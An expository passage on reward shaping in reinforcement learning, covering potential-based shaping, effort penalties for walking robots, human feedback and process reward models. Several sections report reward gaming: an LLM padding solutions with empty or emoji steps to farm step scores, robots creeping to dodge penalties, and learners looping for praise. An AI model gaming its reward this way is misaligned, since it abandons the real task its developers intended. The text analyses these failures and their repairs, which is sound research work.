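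The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, including when the software cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ adds that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

The direction reward can fail in this way even if every move succeeds. Suppose a charger ten cells to the left is worth 10 points, one ten cells to the right is worth 5, and γ = 1. With 1 point for each step right and −1 for each step left, going left returns 10 − 10 = 0 and going right returns 5 + 10 = 15. Setting the potential to zero at both chargers changes the reward for the last step right from 1 to −9 and for the last step left from −1 to 9. Going left then returns 10 and going right returns 5, as the designer intended. In the *Sonic* reward described earlier, the end term is kept on purpose because getting further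 through a level is part of the goal.

The rule about end states also explains why a living bonus matters only if the agent can end the episode. A constant reward c per step is the potential-based reward for Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the episode can end, the end state must have zero potential, so the final step must earn c/(1 − γ), which is 100 points for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. This equals the discounted total the agent would have collected by surviving forever. An ordinary living bonus omits this final reward, so the agent loses reward by finishing.

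### Potentials for actions

A fixed bonus for an action type is generally not a difference of state potentials. Potential-based shaping gives the same reward to any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state, but a bonus can reward one more than the other. An agent can also keep earning the bonus by repeating a rewarded action that leaves the state unchanged.

A designer might try to get around this by recording the number of past tool calls, n, in the state and setting Φ = bn. With γ = 1, each call earns b when the agent makes it. But the potential must be zero at the end, so the last step deducts b for every call. The shaping reward encourages calls during the episode, but the deduction cancels the bonuses in the total. A bonus that isn't deducted is an action preference, which the theorem doesn't cover.

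Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, so that a designer can recommend an action directly. In one version, called look-ahead advice, the extra reward depends on the next action a′ as well:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The terms cancel as before, but the remaining term, −Φ(s,a), depends on the action the agent is choosing. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it compares actions, and choose the one with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), where Q is the value it has learned from the shaped reward.

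Suppose the true values are 5 for "right" and 4 for "left", and the designer recommends "right" with a potential of 2. The agent learns values of 3 and 4. If it chose the action with the higher learned value, it would go left, although both the true values and the advice favour "right". Adding the potential back restores 5 and 4. The advice still helps at the start of training, when all learned values are zero, because the added potential makes the agent try "right" first.

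### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

Experts often find it easier to say "reward moving right" than to supply a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any such advice into potentials automatically. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second value function, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. If R† is the advised reward, the second function eventually satisfies

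$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\dagger}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$$

Rearranging this shows that γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals R† on average, so the agent receives roughly the reward the expert suggested, but in potential form. The researchers argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent doesn't need to add anything back when it chooses actions. On the 20-by-20 grid, their agent learned faster than one without advice and avoided the cycle that trapped the agent with the plain bonus.

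*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, corrects an error in the argument. The potential keeps changing during training, and the amount missing from the agent's values at time t is the current potential Φ_t, not the initial Φ₀. Starting the potential at zero therefore removes the need for a correction only at the first step.

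The algebra also suggests that the original claim was too strong. Once Φ has settled, the agent's learned values are those for the sum of the original and advised rewards, so an agent that simply follows them acts as if it had received the advice as a plain bonus. Before Φ settles, the extra reward differs from the advice, which may be why the agent on the large grid escaped the cycle.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid with deliberately bad advice, which rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent failed to learn the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. When the agent added Φ_t back, it did learn the best policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions, so adding the latest Φ counts against those actions more than the earlier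 rewards counted in their favour.

An alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the values Q of the original task and, separately, the values Φ of the reversed advice. It then chooses the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no direct influence. PIES learned the best policy on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on the large grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

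The evidence for the speed-up comes only from small tasks, and the researchers tuned the decay to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they set the decay to 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the decay this way.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) continues this line of work with a method that adds a correction during training to preserve the optimal policies, so the extra reward doesn't need to have the potential form.

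### Learning speed and unfinished training

The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that for Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for every state and action, shaping with a state potential Φ is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward and another instead starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s. If both have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amounts.

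Suppose Φ is 2 in the current state and 3 in the next, the ordinary reward is 0, γ = 1, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The shaped learner starts at 0 everywhere and has a target of 3 − 2 = 1, so its estimate rises by 0.5, to 0.5. The other learner starts at 2 and has a target of 3, so its estimate also rises by 0.5, to 2.5. Within a state, the two learners' estimates differ by the same amount for every action, so any rule that depends only on differences between the estimates for those actions gives both learners the same action probabilities.

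A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of the return from each state. If Φ equals the optimal return, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and an agent whose value estimates start at zero has nothing left to learn about those values. In one experiment from the 1999 paper, moves succeeded with probability 0.8 and each step gave a reward of −1. Klassen explains that Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential because it roughly equals the expected total reward on the way to the goal.

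A poor guess can slow learning badly. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the effect of shaping depends on the initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can help. With Φ = x and γ = 0.99, for example, a step right from cell 10 earns 0.89, but a step right from cell 150 earns −0.51, even if the goal lies further right. Subtracting 200 from every potential would add 2 points to each step before the end and make both rewards positive. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but an agent that starts with estimates of zero would explore differently under each.

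Two agents with the same optimal policies can therefore behave differently when training stops. If a network estimates the returns, it may also represent the shaped values better or worse than the original ones, and shaping is no longer exactly equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. Researchers have tested how much this matters on a simulated humanoid. Parr points out that a bad potential does limited damage because the optimal policy stays the same, but this helps only if training gets close to that policy.

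Potential-based shaping has no effect when GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward, γ = 1, and the potential is zero at the end of the rollout. Shaping then changes every total in the group by −Φ(prompt), and subtracting the group's mean removes this amount. The advantages are the same as without shaping, so the model learns neither faster nor slower.

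## Penalties on effort and jerky motion in robots

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation, with a reward for following a commanded velocity and small penalties for effort and jerky movement. Two robots that cover the same ground at the same speed can then earn different rewards, depending on how hard their motors work and how abruptly their commands change. Unlike a potential-based reward, these penalties don't cancel over an episode. Engineers want the penalties to remain because they prefer a robot that covers the ground without overheating a motor.

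### The usual terms

The policy of a walking robot typically outputs a target angle for each joint dozens of times a second, and a simple controller converts these targets into torques, or turning forces. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists the rewards for seven robots, including the four-legged ANYmal. ANYmal earns 1 point per step for exactly following the commanded forward and sideways velocity, and the first three penalties in the table reduce this reward. The last penalty comes from *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which describes training a smaller four-legged robot, the A1. In the formulas, τ is the torque at joint j, q is the joint's angle, a is its target angle, and each dot means a rate of change.

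| Penalty | Quantity per step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | 0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | $\sum_j \ddot{q}_j^2$ | 0.00000025 |
| Action rate | $\sum_j (a_{j,t} - a_{j,t-1})^2$ | 0.01 |
| Energy | $\sum_j \tau_j \dot{q}_j$ | 0.04 |

The weights are small because the quantities are large. If ANYmal's 12 motors each exert 30 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 10,800 and the torque penalty is about 0.11. Squaring also penalizes sudden changes more than gradual ones, so a target that jumps by 1 in a single step incurs ten times the penalty of one that moves by 0.1 in each of ten steps. Torque and energy penalties differ most when the robot stands with bent knees, because its motors exert torque without turning and so incur a torque penalty but no energy penalty.

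### Movement without a cost

Ordinary simulators don't model wear, and the best action in them is often the most forceful one available. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) derives this for systems in which an action affects the motion in proportion to its size, as a motor's torque does. Let the action a lie between −1 and 1, and let k be the value of one more unit of action at some moment. With no cost, the agent maximises ka, so it should push with full force one way or the other, which is called bang-bang control. If the cost is the size of a, it should do nothing when k is between −1 and 1 and otherwise use full force. If the cost is a², it maximises ka − a², and the best action is k/2, capped at −1 and 1. At k = 0.8, the best actions in the three cases are 1, 0 and 0.4.

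Seyde and colleagues also tested how much simulated robots need moderate actions. In four learning algorithms, they replaced the usual policy with one that could choose only the two extremes for each motor. This policy learned about as well as the usual one on most tasks. The usual policies could choose anything in between, but they also learned to use mainly extreme actions, particularly on a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner.

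Fu and colleagues found that without the energy penalty, all their policies tapped the feet rapidly on the ground, which could burn out the motors and wouldn't transfer to the real robot. With the penalty, the A1 robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, although nothing in the reward described a gait. It used less energy per metre than a conventional controller with a preset gait: 30.7 units compared with 87.0 for walking, 41.2 with 77.2 for trotting, and 90.7 with 93.9 for bouncing. The conventional controller did not optimise the swing of the legs for energy, so the comparison was not a demanding one.

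The energy penalty also made several other penalties unnecessary. Torque, joint speed, foot slip and changes in action all fell during training, although the reward penalised none of them. But the energy penalty was not enough by itself to produce good gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained ten policies on flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, all ten developed unstable gaits. A single policy trained on every speed at once learned only to walk and trot, so they had it imitate three specialist policies first.

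Penalties can also reduce performance. When Seyde and colleagues penalised large and rapidly changing actions, the movements became gentler and smoother, but the four-legged runner scored lower on the original reward. The policies became only slightly more robust to faults such as noisy or delayed sensors. The simulated score doesn't measure strain on the motors, so the drop doesn't show that the penalty was a mistake.

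### Standing still

A robot can avoid most effort penalties by not moving. Whether this is its best policy depends on how much reward it gives up. For ANYmal, Sabatini and colleagues use the velocity reward

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{error}^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where the error is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A robot that ignores a command to walk at 1 metre per second earns only 0.02 points per step. If the command is 0.5 metres per second it earns 0.37, and at 0.2 it earns 0.85. With the slowest of these commands, walking can gain at most 0.15 points per step, so standing still becomes the better choice once walking adds more than that in penalties. An engineer who tunes the weights only on fast walking could miss this.

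In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the A1 robot learned to stand still after about 500 of 15,000 rounds of training, then began to walk. Standing still was easier to learn, but walking earned more reward. The survival bonus exactly offsets the penalty for ignoring the speed command, so standing still earns zero. Walking at 0.375 metres per second earns 7.5 points per step minus 0.04 times the power in watts, so it earns more than standing still as long as it uses less than about 190 watts. If the paper's energy figures are in joules, the finished gait used about 11 watts.

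The robot may never start moving if the reward is harder to find. Seyde and colleagues gave some tasks a sparse reward and added an action penalty. Ordinary policies then minimised the penalty, which blocked exploration and left them with a return of zero. The policy restricted to extreme actions solved the same tasks. All its actions have the same size and incur the same penalty, so the penalty can't steer it towards inaction.

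Robots can hesitate for reasons other than effort. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a method called Deep Tracking Control, described hesitation in front of difficult terrain as common in reinforcement learning for legged robots. It attributed the hesitation to insufficient exploration, with most agents failing at the task while a few earn more on average by refusing to act. The reward used in the paper also penalised joint power, which further favours refusing to act, but the paper did not test whether this penalty contributed to hesitation.

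In Jenelten and colleagues' method, a separate planner chooses where the robot should put its feet, and the policy learns to follow the plan. To discourage hesitation, they penalised differences between consecutive plans. The plan changes little if the robot carries it out, but the planner has to revise it if the robot stops short.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that the problem persists, with a policy trained from scratch tending to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. The usual remedy is to reward progress towards a position, but this robot cannot track its position, so it receives a bonus when its forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed. The robot loses the bonus if it halts, but it does not have to match the command exactly while it crosses an obstacle.

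### Putting effort off

Discounting can make delaying effort worthwhile. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained the ANYmal robot to reach a target up to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. The task reward came only in the last second, while penalties for torque, acceleration, collisions and abrupt actions accumulated throughout. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

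With γ = 0.99, a cost of 5 that the robot puts off for 100 steps counts as

$$5 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 1.8$$

The task reward comes at the same time either way, so waiting leaves the robot about 3.2 points better off. Waiting is worthwhile even if the late run takes up to 2.7 times as much effort, though this limit falls to about 1.1 times at γ = 0.999. This result depends on the reward coming at a fixed time. If the robot earned its reward on arrival, waiting would also postpone the reward, and any trip worth making now would be worth less later.

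Rudin and colleagues wanted the robot to minimise its actual, undiscounted energy use, but PPO needs some discounting to train stably. They added a penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This penalty is another action preference, and the robot can avoid it by creeping along just above the speed threshold.

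### A different gait

Penalties can change how a robot moves even when it still reaches the same place. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) used this effect deliberately in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*. The Go2-W has four legs, each ending in a powered wheel. Under the manufacturer's controller, it mostly rolled, and its legs gradually spread outward, which strained the hips. It stopped halfway through a 2.8-kilometre course when a hip motor reached 86 °C.

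The researchers wanted the robot to lift its feet regularly so that the hips could return to their normal angle. Two of their penalties turned out to matter. The first measures how unevenly the four legs share the torque. The second, for action curvature, is

$$\sum_j \frac{|\ddot{a}_j|}{(1+\dot{a}_j^2)^{3/2}}$$

where ȧ is the change in an action since the last step and ä is the change in that change. An action that goes 0, 1, 2 has no curvature at the last step and costs nothing. One that goes 0, 1, 0 costs about 0.71. The ordinary action-rate penalty would charge both the same, so the curvature term leaves more room for large, steady movements such as a step.

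In a test with three training runs per condition, Matsuzawa and colleagues lowered these penalties to the values they had used for a rolling policy on rough ground. When they weakened only the penalty for uneven effort, the robot still stepped. When they weakened only the curvature penalty, one run produced a rolling gait and the other two collapsed during training. When they weakened both, all three runs produced rolling. Reducing the weights to a third and a fifth of their former values was enough to change the gait, without removing either penalty. Three runs are too few to estimate how often training would collapse.

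The new policy's stepping gait kept the motors cooler. In a test at 28 °C, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller, which then shut down, but levelled off at around 60 °C under the new policy. Stepping reduced average squared torque over the run from 20.5 to 7.8 at the hips, but increased the total across joint types from 40.3 to 46.3. A standard penalty on total squared torque would therefore have favoured the manufacturer's controller, even though it let the motor overheat.

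The new stepping gait did worse on stairs than the rolling one. In simulation, the stepping policy succeeded at least 90% of the time only on steps up to 7 centimetres high, compared with 23 centimetres for the rolling policy. The engineers used the rolling policy for stairs and the stepping policy everywhere else, and the robot completed the full course six times without overheating.

Rudin and colleagues point out that a velocity reward also favours many small steps and a trotting gait, which keeps the body's speed nearly constant. Engineers often counter this with a bonus for keeping the feet in the air longer. When the reward depended only on the final position, ANYmal no longer needed this bonus and learned an asymmetric gait. It also learned to walk in only one direction and had to turn round to go anywhere else.

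### Paying for the task at the end

The late reward that encouraged waiting also reduced the conflict between the task and the penalties. Under a velocity reward, a robot that slows down before a jump loses reward at every step. If only its final position counts, it can slow down, take a detour or choose a gentler gait without losing task reward, as long as it arrives in time. Rudin and colleagues compared three rewards in simulation and recorded the hardest terrain that each policy crossed at least 95% of the time.

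| Terrain | Velocity reward | Position reward at every step | Position reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The researchers did not tune the middle version separately, which may exaggerate its disadvantage on stairs and slopes. The gain over the velocity reward on gaps and pits is too large for tuning alone to explain, since moving at a constant speed is a poor way to jump or climb. At low speeds, the position-based policies also used less squared torque per metre than the velocity-based one.

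The late reward made training less reliable. The value model had to predict a reward that arrived only if the robot survived to the end, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. The robot also needed a bonus for moving towards the target. The software removed this bonus once the task reward reached half its maximum, so the bonus could help the robot find the target without affecting the reward it finally learned to maximise.

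### Changing the weights during training

Engineers can also start with weak effort penalties and strengthen them once the robot can walk. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such scheme, Effort Weight Adaptation, which adjusts the effort weight during training to reduce conflict with the gait's other goals. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) also proposes adapting the weights in a locomotion reward instead of tuning them by hand.

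A schedule can keep the penalties from blocking exploration, but it can't help if standing still is the best policy under the final weights. It also doesn't remove the incentive to postpone effort, which depends on the discount factor and when the reward arrives.

### Limits instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the question of how much effort should cost with the question of how much is acceptable. The agent maximises the task return J subject to a limit d on some expected cost C:

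$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

The Lagrangian method, a common way to enforce a limit on effort or jerky motion, adds a penalty and adjusts its weight automatically. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while it stays below. A robot that already walks within the limit gains nothing by moving less, so it has less incentive to stand still than under a fixed penalty.

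*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which explicit limits made legged robots' controllers easier to interpret and tune, because engineers could state the limits in physical units. An engineer can look up a motor's torque limit in newton-metres, but not the right weight for a penalty on squared torque. But those studies' methods needed a separate value function for each constraint, and training became less stable as constraints were added.

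Constraints as Terminations avoids the extra value functions. When the robot breaks a limit, the software ends the episode with some probability, and the robot loses its future rewards. Ordinary PPO can train with this method, even with many constraints. But the method works as intended only if the future rewards are positive. If a robot would otherwise earn 1 point per step, a 10% chance of termination lowers its expected return by about 10 points at γ = 0.99. If it would otherwise earn −1 point per step, the same chance raises its expected return by about 10, so training encourages it to break the limit. The lunar paper notes that earlier work had not examined how such terminations interact with the rest of the reward.

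One safeguard is to prevent the total reward from becoming negative. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) sets the reward for a step to zero whenever the penalties exceed the positive terms, so that large penalties don't destabilise training. This also removes the benefit of ending an episode early. But a very wasteful movement and a slightly wasteful one can then both earn zero, which gives the robot no immediate reason to prefer the second.

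Terminations also teach the robot about a limit only after it has crossed it. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead uses a penalty that begins at a chosen fraction of the limit and rises smoothly as the robot approaches it. An older technique, the logarithmic barrier, also penalizes the robot before it reaches the limit, but its penalty grows without bound near the limit, which makes it hard to train a robot that starts out exceeding it. The paper's penalty is a compromise between a limit and a weighted penalty, since it ignores moderate effort but takes effect before the robot reaches the limit.

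*ECO* (2026) makes energy a constraint in humanoid walking, and *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets engineers set different limits for training and for the finished robot. A limit that is too tight can still distort behaviour. If a robot can't climb a step within its torque limit, it must either exceed the limit or fail to climb the step.

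### Potential-based rewards on a humanoid

Potential-based shaping suits reward terms meant to guide learning rather than to penalise something actually undesirable. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid learning to run. All versions used the same velocity rewards and penalties for torque and action rate. The researchers added three posture terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. One version rewarded good posture at every step, and another rewarded only improvements in posture.

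Potential-based rewards sped up learning considerably in earlier studies on simple tasks, but only marginally on the humanoid. Their larger benefit there was more consistent results. Over ten runs, the variance of the final score was 0.946 with potential-based terms, 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with no posture terms.

Jeon and colleagues also varied the reward weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, and the potential-based version changed much less than the direct one. A strong direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways. With the direct height reward, the robot kept its body at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, whereas the potential-based robot ran at 0.639 metres.

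Without posture terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and both versions of the terms corrected this. A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still correct the gait if training without it gets stuck on an inferior one. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the inward stance helped the robot avoid falling early in training. However, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged did not hold exactly in their experiment, because they left the discount factor out of the shaping formula to keep training stable. With γ = 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm, this omission leaves a direct posture reward at about 1% of full strength.

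The experiment doesn't test potential-based effort penalties. There is little reason to use them, because they cancel out over an episode and so can't favour a gentle gait over a violent one.

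## Feedback on steps instead of results

An engineer who penalises torque wants the robot to use less of it, but a person who praises an agent's step may only mean that the step was correct. Standard reinforcement learning counts both the penalty and the praise towards the total reward for an episode, and maximising that total can produce behaviour that the person never meant to encourage.

### Praise as a signal

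In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied what people mean by praise, using a game about training dogs. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a yard of three by three tiles. It should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1.

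In one six-step loop, the dog goes up twice and right once, all correctly, then down into the garden, down again, and left out of the garden to where it started. A teacher who praises right steps and scolds wrong ones would give four praises and two scoldings. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), the first report of the data, reports that participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A learner that maximises praise would therefore keep walking the loop and put off entering the house. Most participants seemed to know how a dog would value the feedback, since 35 of them said it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

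Most people gave feedback in one of two ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth.

In later experiments, people could adjust their feedback as a dog improved. They gave less praise over time but never stopped praising the steps along the way. After two days of perfect behaviour, the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and after seven it earned +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

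The most direct test had 180 people train learning programs for ten short days. Two of the six programs treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted, and the other four maximised it. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the first two consistently learned to enter the house. The teachers did not reduce their praise for the programs that exploited it. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six programs by rewarding only entry to the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards, so the task was teachable. The pattern held when the programs stopped exploring at random and when the game showed children instead of dogs. People also seem to treat feedback they receive as evidence about what the teacher wants. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless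 punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one.

Ho and colleagues note that the two kinds of learner behave alike if they ignore future feedback. Each then takes whichever action earns the most immediate praise, so the prospect of earning more praise by going in a loop doesn't affect its choice. This works if the teacher praises only correct steps, but if the teacher praises every step onto the path, the learner still can't tell which way to go along it.

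### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

People can compare short clips of behaviour instead of praising single steps. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a charger. One clip shows two steps towards the charger and another shows two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

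In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that people judge clips by regret, the return that the choices in a clip gave up compared with the best available choices. A step away from the charger loses 1 point and adds a step to the way back, which loses another, so it has a regret of 2. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4 and the first has none. If people's choices depend on regret, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. In their 2022 study, the researchers found that this model fits human choices better than total reward does.

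A function fitted to such choices approximates the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Q\* is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V\* is the return from acting optimally from the start. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. For the robot, a step towards the charger scores 0 and a step away scores −2.

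Developers usually treat the fitted function as a reward and train an agent to maximise its sum. This does no harm if the function is exact. For any discount factor, the highest possible total from any state is then zero, and the agent can get it only by choosing a best action every time. This is equivalent to shaping the original reward with the potential Φ = V\*, which also speeds up learning.

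A fitted function has errors, however. As with learned rewards, choices between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's score. This constant can lead an agent that maximises the sum of the scores to avoid the goal or end the episode too early. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state avoids both problems, because the constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

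Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the fitted function in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of them, the researchers could predict which use did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best behaviour ended the episode. All the choices came from a simulated person who followed the regret formula, so the experiment didn't measure how often real human choices would cause trouble.

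Including clips that run past the end of an episode moved the highest score in each state closer to zero. Subtracting each state's highest score would set it to exactly zero, but the researchers advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had judged the clips by total reward.

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, it makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage. It would matter if developers summed the scores over a conversation. Comparisons between responses can't show whether all the scores include an extra point, and if they all did, training on the sum would reward the model for keeping the user talking.

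### When the environment changes

Even an exact advantage can be the wrong reward in a different environment. Suppose the robot's scores of 0 for "right" and −2 for "left" come from an empty corridor. An engineer then puts the robot in front of a barrier, with a side passage three cells back. Pushing against the barrier scores 0. Backing up to the passage scores −6 in total, and reaching the charger adds nothing to offset that. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to push forever, although under the original reward of −1 per step the robot would go round.

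In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward because it depends on what the best policy did in the training environment. The same applies to any shaping reward that has been converted into fixed scores for states and actions. A fixed score for moving right reflects the change in potential that the move used to produce, even if it now leads somewhere else.

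The paper proves two results about transfer. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition. Then a learned reward that also depends only on the state, and gives the right policy in one environment, gives the right policy in all of them. Conversely, a learned reward that works in every environment must depend only on the state.

To learn such a reward from an expert's demonstrations, the researchers split the discriminator's score into two parts:

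$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The first part, g, is the reward given to a new agent. The other two terms have the form of a potential-based reward and absorb any shaping that g would otherwise pick up from the demonstrations. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers the optimal return, each up to a constant. When the researchers changed the environment after learning the reward, agents trained on g behaved optimally or nearly so, whereas methods that ignored shaping failed.

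A later paper, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), notes that the method assumes the true reward depends only on states. Because of this restriction, the method can't represent an expert's preference for saving torque unless the state includes the torque. The unknown constant also causes problems if the new agent can end the episode, since it acts as a bonus or penalty for each step.

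### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually for correctness. People or a program can label the steps used to train it. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program that had a language model write eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Step done" rarely stops a model from reaching the answer, so this method would usually label it correct.

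The researchers then used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and later to write steps of just one word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146.42. With the weights the researchers report, a correct answer was worth 5 points, so six empty steps that scored 0.9 each would have been worth more. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark dropped from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after the first pass through the data. Training with a reward only for correct answers raised it to 30.6%.

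Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, so the model gains nothing by adding more of them. The second repair, differencing, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns only the reward for a correct answer, and the one before it keeps its full score. From any earlier step onward, the later scores cancel:

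$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

This is the look-ahead advice described earlier, with the scores as negative potentials, but it omits the correction that makes the advice neutral. Each step's own score therefore still counts, as the researchers intend, while the scores of later steps don't.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of step scores with the minimum. The worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and every later step receives zero. They implement this by multiplying each score by a weight that grows quickly as the score gets lower, so nearly all the weight is on the worst step. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

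Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the second step is wrong. The table shows the return from each step onward, with γ = 1, a clipping threshold of 0.7 and no reward for the final answer. The last column shows the return from step 1 if the model adds an empty fourth step that scores 0.7.

| Method | From step 1 | From step 2 (wrong) | From step 3 | From step 1, with an empty step added |
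|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Clipping | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Differencing | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step has a positive return, because the good score after it outweighs its own. All three repairs remove the gain from the empty step, but they treat step 1 differently. Clipping and the minimum lower its return for the mistake that followed, which is fair only if step 1 led to the mistake. With differencing, step 1's return depends only on its own score.

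In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the repairs mostly prevented harm. Combining clipping and differencing raised the small model's accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point higher than with the reward for correct answers alone. Across six models, the difference on MATH ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when each model gave its single most likely answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both repairs among ways to stop a model from gaming step scores by repeating itself.

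Cheng and colleagues found a larger gap between the sum and the minimum. In one of their training examples, the model opened with three steps of general thinking, which scored well, and then made mistakes in the solution. Summing the scores made the thinking more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, so the model could learn to think about problems without solving them. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the average score on five mathematics tests was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, close to the 48.3% it reached with a reward for correct answers, and it needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

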